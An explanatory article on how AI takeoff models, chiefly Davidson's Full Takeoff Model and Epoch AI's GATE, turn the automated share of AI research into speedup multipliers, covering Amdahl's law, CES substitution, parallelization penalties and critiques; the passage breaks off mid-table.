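# How takeoff models convert the share of automated AI research into a speedup multiplier

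## What an automated share and a speedup multiplier measure

AI companies now use their AI systems for part of the research that produces the next ones. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research yields better AI sooner, progress could accelerate. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from doing a modest part of the world's intellectual work to doing all of it, and they build mathematical models to estimate how long it will last. A model that includes AI's help with research needs a rule for converting the share of research AI does into a number for how much faster research goes.

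Takeoff models give different estimates of how much faster AI research goes when half of it is automated. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy contains one of the best-known takeoff models, put the speedup at between two and eight times, and later models use other rules. Some of the spread reflects uncertainty about how research works, but much of it comes from the wording, because "half" and "faster" can each mean several things.

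### Half of what

AI research is a loop in which a researcher chooses an experiment, codes it, runs it on a cluster of chips and interprets the result, which guides the next choice. In *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland divide these steps into experiment selection (having ideas, ranking them, making sense of results) and experiment implementation (coding, running, monitoring). They expect AI to take over implementation first, since code offers more training data and is easier to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses a more detailed list from the research institute Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI agents in every category since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents wrote.

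A share of this loop could be a share of its tasks, of the working time it takes or of what it costs. OpenAI's figures show how much these can differ. Measuring by tasks, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of research jobs that would take a person two to four hours. That is a success rate for one range of task lengths, and it hides wide variation, since the agents failed three quarters of the harder coding tasks in one area. Measuring by working time, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in August 2026, which would make the agents' share about 76%. OpenAI did not infer that research was going four times as fast, and expected the overall pace to lag behind such metrics because the tasks that AI does worst take up more and more of people's effort.

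The machines' share of spending is the most misleading of these measures, because it can fall while their contribution grows. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. With fairly strong bottlenecks, if machines do half the tasks and produce four times as much per dollar as people, his formula gives them a third of the budget. If their advantage rises to a hundredfold, their share falls to an eleventh, although research has sped up and they still do half the tasks.

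The automated share, f, is the fraction of research tasks that AI does in place of people, with each task's weight fixed at its importance before automation. Davidson, for instance, weights cognitive tasks by their economic value in 2020. For research, the working time that people used to spend on a task is a reasonable stand-in for its importance, so f = 50% means that AI has taken over the work that used to take up half of researchers' hours.

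The definition is more precise than anything a company can measure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that people spend time gathering context to instruct an AI, and nobody has settled how to count those hours. Lines of code are easy to count but hard to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

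### Faster at what

The speedup also needs a definition, and three different quantities go by that name.

The input multiplier is how many times more effective research work people and AI do per year than people would do without AI. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, estimated a similar multiplier from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If coding took up half of a researcher's time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, a standard economic formula gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times as much output per researcher. The estimate would be lower if the code had become wordier or less useful.

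The progress multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, the multiplier is 5 if one week of work with AI achieves what five weeks without AI would have achieved, provided the project adds little computing power in either case. This number is usually smaller than the input multiplier because research also requires experiments, which need chips. A team that works four times as fast on the same chips has a quarter of the computing power for each hour's worth of work. Redwood Research guesses that software progress scales as labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. A fourfold speedup of labour then makes software improve about 2.15 times as fast. The exponents are uncertain, and Redwood Research also found 0.7 or 0.3 plausible for labour, which would give 2.6 or 1.5.

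The overall pace of AI progress also depends on hardware. Many forecasters track it with effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP spent on training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Because hardware and software multiply, their growth rates add, so AI that improves only software speeds up only one of the two. Redwood Research credits about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. If the contribution from larger training runs stays the same, the overall speedup is 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75. The same AI assistance can therefore be reported as a speedup of 4, 2.15 or 1.75, depending on which quantity is measured. Kokotajlo and Lifland put software's share at about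 half, which would lower the last figure to 1.6.

Mixing these up has practical consequences. Anthropic treats a doubling of its overall rate of progress as a threshold for concern. Kwa, who borrows the 0.55 exponent, calculates that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to reach that threshold. Redwood Research uses the same exponent and gets 5.3. Its figure is higher because it attributes a third of progress to larger training runs, which Kwa's calculation leaves out.

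Each of these multipliers also measures the speedup at a single moment. If AI suddenly doubled the research done per year, software would at first improve faster, but the easier ideas would also run out sooner. For this reason, Jones separates the initial jump in the rate of progress from the longer-run gain, and finds that the longer-run gain is smaller wherever ideas become harder to find.

### Amdahl's law

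The simplest conversion rule comes from computer architecture. Let one pass through the research loop take one unit of time. AI takes over a fraction f of that time and does its part s times as fast, so its part now takes f/s. People still need 1−f for the rest. The speedup is the old time divided by the new:

speedup = 1/((1−f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which Duraisamy (2025) applies in the same form to scientific research in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. With s = 30, automating half of the loop makes it 1.9 times as fast, automating 90% makes it 7.7 times as fast, and automating 99% makes it 23 times as fast. As s grows without limit, the speedup approaches 1/(1−f), which is 2, 10 and 100 for the same shares.

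When 50% of the research is automated, an AI that works 30 times as fast as people already delivers nearly all of the possible gain, so making it faster hardly matters. At 99%, the AI's speed is the main constraint, because at that same speed people account for less than a quarter of the remaining time. The gain is also small when the automated share is small. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, supposes that reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project. A hundredfold speedup of those steps would shorten the project by less than 5%.

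### When plenty in one task makes up for scarcity in another

Amdahl's law assumes that each pass through the research loop needs the same amount of coding, running and interpreting as before. Actual research is more flexible. If code takes almost no effort to write, a team can check every experiment for bugs before running it, or build an elaborate test that answers several questions at once. The extra code then replaces some of the computing power and some of the thought.

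Economists describe this give with a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which combines many tasks into one output. For two equally important tasks, with amounts a and b, it is

output = (½·a^ρ + ½·b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The substitution parameter, ρ, sets how far a large amount of a can make up for a shortage of b. Kwa compares the case of ρ = 1 to butter and margarine, which can replace each other. As ρ approaches negative infinity, a and b become like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are worth nothing without right shoes to match.

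Let a be the amount of coding done and b the amount of all other work, both starting at 1. Suppose AI raises a to 30, or lets it grow without limit, while people do as much of the other work as before, so b stays at 1.

| ρ | Output with 30 times the coding | Output with unlimited coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (butter and margarine) | 15.5 | no limit |
| 0 | 5.5 | no limit |
| −0.5 | 2.9 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.9 | 2 |
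| −∞ (shoes) | 1 | 1 |

Every row with ρ below zero has a ceiling on the speedup. Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks in this range "weak links" because total output stays finite unless output on every task is infinite. The row for ρ = −1 matches Amdahl's law exactly, as Benjamin Jones notes, because both are harmonic means of the speeds of the parts. Raising ρ from −1 to −0.5 doubles the ceiling.

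Some economists quote the elasticity of substitution, σ, instead of ρ. The conversion is ρ = (σ−1)/σ, so Jones and Tonetti's baseline of σ = 0.5 is equivalent to ρ = −1.

### Finite speed, reallocation and crowding

Three further choices separate one takeoff model from another, even where they agree on f and ρ.

AI speed, s, is finite, which limits how much more of an automated task AI can do than people did before. A restaurant that buys a dishwashing machine gets its plates back sooner, but each load still takes a few minutes, and the restaurant has room for only so many machines. With AI, the extra output can come from faster work or from more copies working at once. Calculations that let s go to infinity give an upper limit on the speedup, and how close research comes to that limit depends on how much computing power a company uses to run its AI.

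Reallocation means moving people from the tasks that AI has taken over to the tasks that remain. In the restaurant, the person who used to wash plates now helps to cook. If AI takes over half of research and everyone moves to the other half, the remaining tasks get twice as many people. Total output then doubles if the AI keeps pace on its half. In general, when AI takes over a share f of research, the gain is 1/(1−f), before counting any benefit from AI that does more than people did. This optimistically assumes that someone who used to write code is as good at choosing experiments as the people who already did that.

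Reallocation is easy to count twice, because 1/(1−f) is also the limit of Amdahl's law. Suppose a lone researcher spends half her time coding, and coding then takes no time. She spends the freed hours on the other steps and completes twice as many loops a year, even if extra code can't make up for a shortage of anything else. In the table's row for ρ = −1, people don't move between tasks, and the factor of two comes entirely from surplus code making up for what is scarce. A model that combines ρ = −1 with free movement of people includes both effects, so its ceiling for f = 50% is four. Jones and Tonetti's expression for the gain from concentrating labour on fewer tasks, (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ)), also gives four at σ = 0.5. Two forecasters who both say they use Amdahl's bottlenecks could therefore differ by a factor of two for this reason alone.

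The parallelization penalty, λ, is an exponent on research input. It is below 1 because doubling the number of researchers working at once less than doubles progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland give the example that nine women cannot make a baby in a month. With λ = 0.5, four times the researchers produce twice the progress, and thirty times the researchers produce about five and a half times the progress.

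Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, attributes the penalty to duplicated work and to experiments with steps that must wait for earlier ones. A factory with twice the inputs can at least make twice as much of the same product, but a second research team that rediscovers the first team's algorithm adds almost nothing. A million AI researchers would need some way to avoid repeating one another. The penalty therefore applies mainly to adding copies. Redwood Research accordingly rates a company with four times the staff well below one whose staff all work four times as fast, although an s that combines speed and copies would rate the two companies equally.

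Trammell doubts that a constant exponent λ is enough, because however small λ is, enough researchers could still produce progress at any speed. He argues that a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, no matter how many engineers it added, because improvements need several rounds of building and testing. In his model, the available tools cap the research effort a field can use at one time, and the cap rises only as those tools improve. Whether this cap would limit automated AI research is an empirical question that, he says, researchers have barely studied.

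## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model: a range set by bottlenecks

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model to estimate how many years will pass between AI that could automate 20% of the world's cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it. Epoch AI wrote the code and put the model on a website where visitors can enter their own assumptions, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

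The model runs in small time steps. At each step, the effective compute in the largest training run so far determines the share of tasks that AI can do. People and AI then do research on chips and algorithms, and the improvements, along with rising budgets, make a larger training run possible at the next step. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* identifies three CES functions as the model's core, one each for hardware research, software research, and ordinary goods and services. The two research functions convert the share of automated tasks into faster research.

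### The effective FLOP gap

Takeoff in this model ends with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that could do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than to train AI that could do 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess is 10,000. He assumes that with 2020 algorithms, it would take 10^36 operations to train AGI and 10^32 to train AI that could do 20% of tasks.

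Davidson considers any gap from 10-fold to 100-million-fold plausible, because the evidence is indirect. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, used about 300 times as much training compute as its predecessor. After comparing the two models, Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about 100,000. Brain size suggests a much smaller gap. In people, a 10% bigger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. If that relationship held over a tenfold increase, which Davidson admits is a heroic extrapolation, the gain would be about 120 points, enough to go from 20% of tasks to all of them. A model ten times as large needs roughly 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be about 100.

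AI may be very good at some tasks long before it can do others, but the brain-size argument relies on a single scale of intelligence. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson notes that machines may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people farmed, using methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. The gap would also be large if AI could learn the easiest fifth of tasks from short exercises but had to train on month-long projects to learn the others.

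It's hard to automate 20% of a job, because the tasks depend on each other and companies have organized the work around one person who knows the full context. Davidson counts a task as automatable only if companies could profitably reorganize their work around the AI within a year. By the time AI meets that standard for 20% of tasks, it may be close to meeting it for all of them.

The model also requires values for the shares in between. With Davidson's best-guess gap, the code sets the effective compute needed to automate 50% of tasks at about 50 times the amount needed for 20%. Automating the remaining half takes a further increase of about 200 times.

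### From automated share to research input

Suppose software research consists of many equally important tasks, and workers divide their time evenly among them. Let the amount of work on each task be 1, so that total research input is also 1. If AI takes over a share f of the tasks and all the workers move to the rest, each remaining task gets 1/(1−f) times as much work as before.

Let k be how many times more work AI does on each automated task than people now do on each remaining one. The AI's work per task is then k/(1−f), and the CES function gives

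input = (f·(k/(1−f))^ρ + (1−f)·(1/(1−f))^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The factor 1/(1−f) appears in both terms, so it comes out in front:

input = 1/(1−f) × (f·k^ρ + 1−f)^(1/ρ)

If AI only keeps pace with people, k is 1, the second factor is also 1, and the input multiplier is 1/(1−f). Davidson treats this as the minimum because he counts a task as automated only once AI can do as much of it as people would. Until then, a company has a reason to leave some people on the task. This condition also gets harder to meet as automation proceeds. If AI takes over email and everyone spends the extra time coding, replacing people at coding then takes more AIs.

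If AI is unlimited, k^ρ shrinks to zero, because ρ is negative. The second factor becomes (1−f)^(1/ρ), and the two factors together give the maximum:

maximum input = 1/(1−f)^(1−1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3, so the maximum is the cube of the minimum. When f = 50%, moving people from the automated half of the work to the other half doubles the input. Unlimited AI on the automated half multiplies that by another four, for a total multiplier of eight.

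The table shows both bounds at ρ = −0.5, with two intermediate amounts of AI.

| Automated share (f) | AI keeps pace (k = 1) | k = 10 | k = 100 | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 2 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 17 | 38 | 64 |

The amount of AI hardly affects the multiplier when AI does a fifth of research, but it makes a sixteenfold difference when AI does three quarters. Getting close to the maximum multiplier also takes a lot of AI, since at f = 50%, k has to reach about 340 for the multiplier to get to 90% of its maximum.

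All of the maximums depend on ρ. At ρ = −1, for example, the maximum for f = 50% is only 4. Davidson had only what he calls weakly relevant evidence for the value of ρ, and later work has tried to measure it directly.

For rough estimates, Davidson also uses the case ρ = 0, which has no ceiling. Research input is then the number of people raised to the power 1−f, times AI labour raised to the power f. He uses this to estimate when automation starts to matter more than hiring. If the effective compute available to run AI grows by about 100% a year, AI adds f × 100% to the growth of research input. Davidson expects the human contribution to grow by about 25% a year, so AI overtakes it at f = 25%. Allowing for bottlenecks, he guesses the crossover comes at about 35%.

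### How much AI there is to run

A company's place between the two bounds depends on its runtime compute. In the model, AI takes over a task once someone has trained AI that can do it and there is enough runtime compute to replace everyone who does it now. Any runtime compute beyond that raises k.

Davidson expects AI to be abundant. He assumes that when AI can do about 6% of the world's cognitive work, companies and investors "wake up" to its value, and the share of the world's compute running AIs on software research then rises quickly to a cap. His summary for Open Philanthropy puts the cap at about 20%, and his longer *Takeoff speeds report* puts it at about 10%. The difference matters little if AI is abundant. For example, at f = 50%, halving k from 100 to 50 lowers the input multiplier from 6.6 to 6.1.

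Davidson also gives AGI a one-time, roughly 60-fold advantage over human researchers because it can think faster, needs no sleep or leisure, and can be copied from its most productive version. He chose this number by judgement, but a large error in it would also have only a modest effect at the top of the range, because it multiplies the amount of AI labour.

One of Davidson's examples shows why he expects runtime compute to be abundant. Suppose training AGI takes 10^32 operations over four months, and a tenth of the same computing power then runs AGIs that do software research. If each AGI needs 10^16 operations a second, there will be 100 million of them. The model starts with 1.6 million people in software research in 2022, and Davidson says even this is 10 to 100 times too many, because he derived it from the sector's share of world output without correcting for its high salaries and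 equipment costs. The overcount makes k too low, but he expects little effect on the results, because the size of training runs usually limits which tasks AI can take over, and runtime compute seldom does.

Spare runtime compute can also raise the automated share. OpenAI found that when a model wrote 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and then picked the best, its performance improved as much as if it were 30 times larger. An AI slightly too weak for a task may therefore be able to do it with more runtime compute. When Davidson includes this effect, full automation arrives about five years earlier in his best-guess scenario.

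### Work that AI labour cannot replace

The two bounds apply only to cognitive tasks. Hardware research also needs equipment to test materials and new chip designs, and Davidson assigns this capital a fixed share of the research tasks, which neither people nor AI can do. In software research, compute for experiments takes the place of the equipment. Davidson measures this compute in physical computing power, so better algorithms do not add to it.

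This block limits research even when AI is unlimited. If capital has weight α and its amount stays at 1, the other term in the CES function vanishes as AI labour grows, which leaves a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI with no extra equipment could multiply hardware research by about 100, but the output of the whole economy by only about 6. He has defended the contrast with a thought experiment in which billions of copies of the smartest minds run at 100 times human speed. He argues that they could speed up research a great deal, but could not increase the supply of goods and services nearly as much unless technology also improved.

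For hardware research, Davidson's best guess for α is 0.3. A ceiling of 100 then corresponds to a ρ of about −0.26 between equipment and cognitive work, a weaker bottleneck than the −0.5 he assumes between cognitive tasks. If ρ were −0.5 here too, the ceiling would be only 11.

The block reduces the speedup even when research is far below the ceiling. At f = 50%, cognitive work increases by a factor of 2 to 8. With α = 0.3 and ρ = −0.26, this increases hardware research input by a factor of only 1.6 to 3.8.

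### From research input to faster progress

Davidson next discounts research input for crowding, using a parallelization penalty λ that he calls a "stepping on toes" effect. In the model's best-guess setting, λ is 0.7, so doubling the input makes progress about 1.6 times as fast, and multiplying it by eight makes progress about 4.3 times as fast.

Davidson guesses that early in takeoff, automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast. With λ = 0.7 and no limit from experiments, the bounds would be 1.2 and 1.6 for 20% automation, and 1.4 and 2.9 for 40%. Both guesses are in the lower half of their range, even though he expects companies to run a great many AIs. One possible reason is a shortage of equipment and experiment compute.

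Ideas also become harder to find. Davidson assumes that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research doubles the efficiency of software r times, and his best guess for r is 1.25. He started from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, on which the efficiency of algorithms had grown by about 52% a year while spending on computer vision research grew by about 20%. This gives an r of roughly 2.5. He then halved it, because researchers get quick feedback on ImageNet and would probably make slower progress towards a kind of AI that nobody has built. He considers values from 0.8 to 5 possible.

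He got these numbers without allowing for crowding, and the same data would fit a smaller λ combined with a larger r, because the historical record determines only the product of the two. If λ is 0.7, an r of about 1.8 fits as well as an r of 1.25 does with no crowding. But λ still matters for automation, because it determines how much progress speeds up when research input suddenly jumps.

*Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline* finds that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years in the best-guess scenario and about two years in the scenario with Davidson's aggressive settings. At λ = 0.1, eight times the research input would make progress only 1.2 times as fast. This is a severe test, though, because if r stays the same while λ falls, the model no longer matches the historical record from which Davidson estimated r.

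Diminishing returns also shrink the initial speedup over time. Suppose cumulative research spending grows by 25% a year, so that software improves by about 31% a year. AI then doubles the yearly research input, after adjusting for crowding, and automation goes no further. Software at first improves twice as fast, by about 62% a year. But the stock of past research also grows faster, so the rate falls to about 45% after two years and about 36% after five. In the long run, software is about 2.4 times as good as it would have been without AI's contribution, but it improves at the original 31% a year.

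Davidson makes the same point in a footnote to his claim that automating half of research tasks would at least double the pace of progress. He says the estimate is roughly right if the effective FLOP gap is very narrow, because AI crosses it before returns diminish much. If the gap is wide, the estimate could be much too high. The full simulation avoids this problem by recalculating the stock of past research at every step.

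Once AI does all the cognitive work, better software adds to the research workforce directly, because the same chips can run more AIs. If r (or r × λ, with crowding) is above 1, each doubling of software takes less time than the one before, even with no new chips. Davidson gives about a 65% chance that this happens for a while. He also expects r to fall as the best ideas run out, which would end the acceleration.

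### How long takeoff lasts

Without help from AI, effective compute in the largest training run would grow about threefold a year through bigger budgets, better chips and better algorithms. At that rate, a simple calculation gives a takeoff of about eight years for a gap of 10,000. The full model includes more obstacles to spending money quickly, and it gives about 12 years without automation and about five with it.

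Automation thus makes takeoff about 2.5 times as short, far less than the multipliers for high automated shares might suggest. AI does only a small part of research when takeoff begins, and the large multipliers come near the end. (Davidson gets the same factor of 2.5 from a toy model in which speed rises as the gap closes.)

To allow for uncertainty, Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with random parameter values (a Monte Carlo simulation). The median takeoff was 2.9 years. Takeoff took less than 0.8 years in 10% of runs and more than 12.5 years in another 10%. The model's documentation gives a median of 3.6 years.

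The median is lower than the five years in the best-guess scenario for two reasons. Davidson discarded parameter combinations that implied AI could already do more than 1% of the world's cognitive work or 5% of AI research, which reduced the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. He also allowed that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In that case, AI may already do 40% of research by the time it can do 20% of the economy's cognitive work, so takeoff begins with research already moving faster.

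The answer therefore depends on the starting point. The median rises from 2.9 to 4.3 years if the period is measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in hardware and software research instead of tasks in the economy.

In the median results, most of the acceleration comes late. Software doubles every 2.4 years when full automation is five years away and every 1.2 years when it is two years away. With one year left, it doubles about every ten weeks.

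Davidson's personal estimates differ somewhat from the simulation's. His median is three years for the economy and five for AI research. He thinks a takeoff of under a year is more likely than the simulation suggests, because AI might improve in a sudden jump that a smooth model cannot represent. Otherwise, he expects takeoff to last about 30% longer than in the simulation, because companies will need time to deploy AI, move people to new work and gather data.

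### Which parameters matter most

To find out which assumptions drive these results, Davidson moved each parameter from its most conservative value to its most aggressive one and left the others alone. He ranks them in this order of importance for the length of takeoff:

1. the effective compute needed to train AGI
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the parallelization penalty
4. the returns to software research
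5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how strongly the remaining cognitive tasks hold back research
7. how far longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run

The bottleneck between cognitive tasks, which determines whether the maximum multiplier from automating half of research is 4 or 8, ranks only sixth. It matters mostly in the middle of takeoff. When AI does very little of the research, even unlimited AI adds little, and when AI does all the cognitive tasks, no human tasks remain to slow research. The parallelization penalty, by contrast, reduces the effect of every increase in research input, from people or AI, throughout takeoff.

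The training requirement matters more than either because it affects both the distance and the speed. The gap between 20% and 100% of tasks can't be larger than the distance from today's AI to AGI, so if AGI is easy to train, the gap must be small. In that case, companies would also be using only a small fraction of the world's chips for their largest training run, so they could enlarge it quickly by using more. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 operations, the median takeoff fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years. The ranking also depends on how wide a range he allowed for each parameter, so it partly reflects where he was most uncertain.

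### If people do not move at once

Both bounds depend on people moving to the remaining tasks as soon as AI takes over the others. If half of the freed researchers found useful work at f = 50%, each remaining task would get 1.5 times as much work as before, and the range would be 1.5 to 6 instead of 2 to 8. If none did, the range would be 1 to 4.

Davidson acknowledges that instant reallocation is unrealistic and that delays would lengthen takeoff. He thinks these delays matter less in AI research than in the wider economy. AI might eliminate a whole occupation, such as truck driving, forcing the drivers to find different work. In AI research, he expects AI to take over parts of a job. A programmer whose AI writes routine code can spend more time designing experiments without changing employer or retraining.

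That argument is convincing for the early stages, when nearly every researcher still has plenty to do. It is less convincing once f reaches 75%, because the upper bound then assumes that everyone in the field can work productively on the remaining tasks, whatever skills those tasks require.

### Outside criticism

The model assumes a spread of task difficulty and uses a single formula to set the training requirements for every automated share, including those below 20%. A critic who examined the model's code found that this can make the easiest tasks easier when AGI is made harder to train. If a user makes AGI 1,000 times harder to train but leaves the 20% level unchanged, companies recognize AI's potential about two and a half years sooner, although the user has learned nothing new about easy tasks.

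When the critic changed the code so that tasks below the 20% level kept their original difficulty, takeoff in this scenario lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Davidson replied that if the harder tasks are close together in difficulty, the easier ones probably are too. That is a reasonable default, but a user with separate evidence about hard tasks cannot enter it without also changing the difficulty of the easy ones.

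The critic also questioned one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives sooner. This happens in the model because a wider gap makes the 20% level easier to reach, so AI starts helping with research earlier. But whatever slows takeoff in reality may also change other parameters. If AI is hard to fit into existing work, for example, the remaining human tasks will probably also be stronger bottlenecks. When the critic widened the gap to 10 million, lowered ρ to −1.25 and removed the option of replacing training compute with longer thinking, takeoff became slower and AGI came later. At ρ = −1.25, the maximum input multiplier for f = 50% is only 3.5.

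Another reader saw little evidence for the kind of growth theory behind the model, in which progress depends on cumulative research and becomes harder over time. Davidson replied that he knew of no better way to predict what happens when research spending grows much faster than in the past. If spending keeps growing at its old rate, the model reproduces the old trend. He used wide ranges for the returns to research because the historical relationship might not last. His defence is strongest for moderate increases in research, because the data he used for r come from a field whose inputs grew by about 20% a year. Automation could multiply research input many times over within a few years.

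The model also starts from a fixed list of tasks, although automation tends to create new ones. Davidson suggests that users who expect many new tasks that AI can't do should lower ρ, so that automated tasks lose importance faster, and should include the new tasks when they estimate what it takes to train AGI. The critic replied that nobody can say which tasks will exist when AGI arrives without first assuming when it arrives and how fast the economy changes before then, both of which the model is meant to forecast.

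## Epoch's GATE model: automation raises output, and output pays for research

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, has no multiplier from automated research because this release does not let AI automate research (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025, *GATE*). Software improves at a rate that depends on how much the world spends on improving it, and the equations do not include the share of that research done by AI.

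In GATE, AI speeds up research only by raising economic output. Larger training runs produce AI that can do more of the economy's tasks. Copies of that AI, which Epoch calls digital workers, do those tasks alongside people, and output rises. A hypothetical planner invests part of the extra output in chips and in research on hardware and software. These investments increase effective compute, which makes even larger training runs possible.

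GATE splits into tasks only the labour that produces the world's output, and the planner buys research with that output. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents the successor to the AI 2027 models, groups GATE with Davidson's model and describes both as splitting hardware and software research into tasks that AI gradually takes over, which is true only of Davidson's model.

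### The share of labour that AI can do

Epoch borrowed the FLOP gap from Davidson but applied it to all human labour, physical as well as cognitive. Let x be the share of labour tasks that AI can do. (The paper calls it f, but it isn't the automated share of research.) Until effective training compute reaches a threshold, x stays at its starting value, x₀. Above the threshold,

x = x₀ + (1−x₀) × (log C − log C₀)/(log C₁ − log C₀)

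Here C is the effective compute in the largest training run, adjusted for how long AI can think about a task. C₀ is the threshold, and C₁ is the amount at which AI can do every task. The formula is linear in the logarithm of C, so each tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks.

In its online documentation, Epoch AI sets C₁ at 10^36.5 operations by default and puts the threshold about 900,000 times lower. It chose a starting share, x₀, of about 10% to match what the world now spends on running AI, rather than by counting tasks. With these values, each tenfold increase in training compute automates about another 15% of all tasks. Going from 20% to 100% automation requires about a 200,000-fold increase, compared with 10,000-fold in Davidson's best guess.

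In its adjustment for thinking time, Epoch assumes that AI can use up to 100,000 times as much runtime compute on a task, and that this makes it as capable as an AI with about 300 times as much training. Training is a one-off cost, but the planner has to pay for the extra runtime compute every time AI does the task.

### Digital workers and the compute budget

Once AI can do a task, the amount it does depends on the runtime compute that the planner assigns to it. One digital worker does as much of a task as one person would. For task i,

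Nᵢ = Cᵢ/Rᵢ

where Nᵢ is the number of digital workers, Cᵢ is the effective compute per year that goes to running AI on the task, and Rᵢ is the compute needed to match one person for a year. The index i runs from 0 for the easiest task to 1 for the hardest. If AI has had enough training for the task, Epoch's default is

Rᵢ = 10^(15 + 9i) operations a year

A digital worker for the hardest task therefore needs a billion times as much compute as one for the easiest. Epoch based the low end on reading printed characters, one of the first tasks AI automated. It based the high end on an estimate of the human brain's computation, which it raised about thirtyfold to account for the brain's efficiency.

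Epoch estimates that at the start of 2025 the world had about 10^28 operations a year available to run AI. If all of it went to one task of medium difficulty, it would supply about 300 million digital workers, but only 10,000 if it went to the hardest task. The world's labour force is 3.6 billion people.

If the largest training run is too small for a task, Rᵢ rises with the square of the shortfall. For example, a task that needs ten times as much training as AI has had takes 100 times as much compute to run. If the shortfall is more than about 300 times, AI can't do the task at all.

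Training and running AI also compete for the same compute:

compute for training + compute for running AI on all tasks ≤ total effective compute

A bigger training run leaves less compute for digital workers this year, but it makes more tasks possible to automate and reduces the compute needed to run hard ones. The planner also has to divide the runtime compute between tasks. At Epoch's default setting for bottlenecks, if one automated task needs ten times as much compute per digital worker as another, the best division gives it about a quarter as many digital workers, so it still uses about two and a half times as much compute in total.

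GATE therefore has no fixed AI speed, s. When AI takes over a task from people, how much more of it gets done depends on the task, the year and the size of the compute budget.

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch, objected to treating labour as something an economy can accumulate. An instance of an AI model can start up to solve a problem and shut down afterwards. In his view, algorithms and specialized equipment are what accumulate. Erdil and colleagues call labour accumulation a metaphor and expect other ways of modelling AI to give similar predictions.

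A more serious simplification is GATE's assumption that software alone can replace people at any task. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* (2025) acknowledges that AI would often need equipment such as robots. In the model, the cost of automating a plumber's work includes the compute but not a robot.

### From digital workers to output

GATE combines the work done on all tasks into a single quantity, effective labour, with a CES function:

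E = (average of Wᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

E is effective labour, and Wᵢ is the number of workers on task i, counting people and, if AI can do the task, digital workers. The substitution parameter, ρ, is −0.65 by default. Epoch based this value on studies of whole economies, which put the elasticity of substitution between 0.45 and 0.87. (Averaging the two corresponding values of ρ gives −0.69, so the default is slightly optimistic even on Epoch's own method.) Estimated this way, ρ describes how strongly a shortage of nurses, for example, holds back an economy with plenty of accountants, and it may not apply to the steps of a research project.

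Output then depends on effective labour and capital:

Y = A × E^(1−α) × K^α

Y is yearly world output, K is the stock of buildings, machines and other ordinary capital, and α (0.35 by default) sets how much capital contributes to output. A is the general level of technology, which Epoch holds constant. Users can add a fixed resource such as land, but the default leaves it out.

Golub's main concern about this part of the model is that ρ is constant. AI that does routine work may at first make experienced staff more valuable, and later supervise or replace them. He thinks many of GATE's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or varied a lot across the economy.

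In GATE, the number of people on each remaining task depends on whether workers can move between tasks. By default, they move immediately from automated tasks to the others. The other option is the opposite extreme, in which nobody ever changes tasks.

Suppose AI can do half of all tasks, and people start with one unit of work on each. AI then raises the amount of work on every automated task to 10 units. If nobody moves, each remaining task still gets 1 unit:

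E = (½ × 10^−0.65 + ½ × 1^−0.65)^(1/−0.65) = 2.1

If everyone moves, each remaining task gets 2 units:

E = (½ × 10^−0.65 + ½ × 2^−0.65)^(1/−0.65) = 3.7

With capital unchanged, output is E^0.65 times its original level, which is 1.6 times if nobody moves and 2.3 times if everyone does. The table shows how this changes with more AI.

| Work on each automated task | Output if nobody moves | Output if everyone moves |
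|---|---|---|
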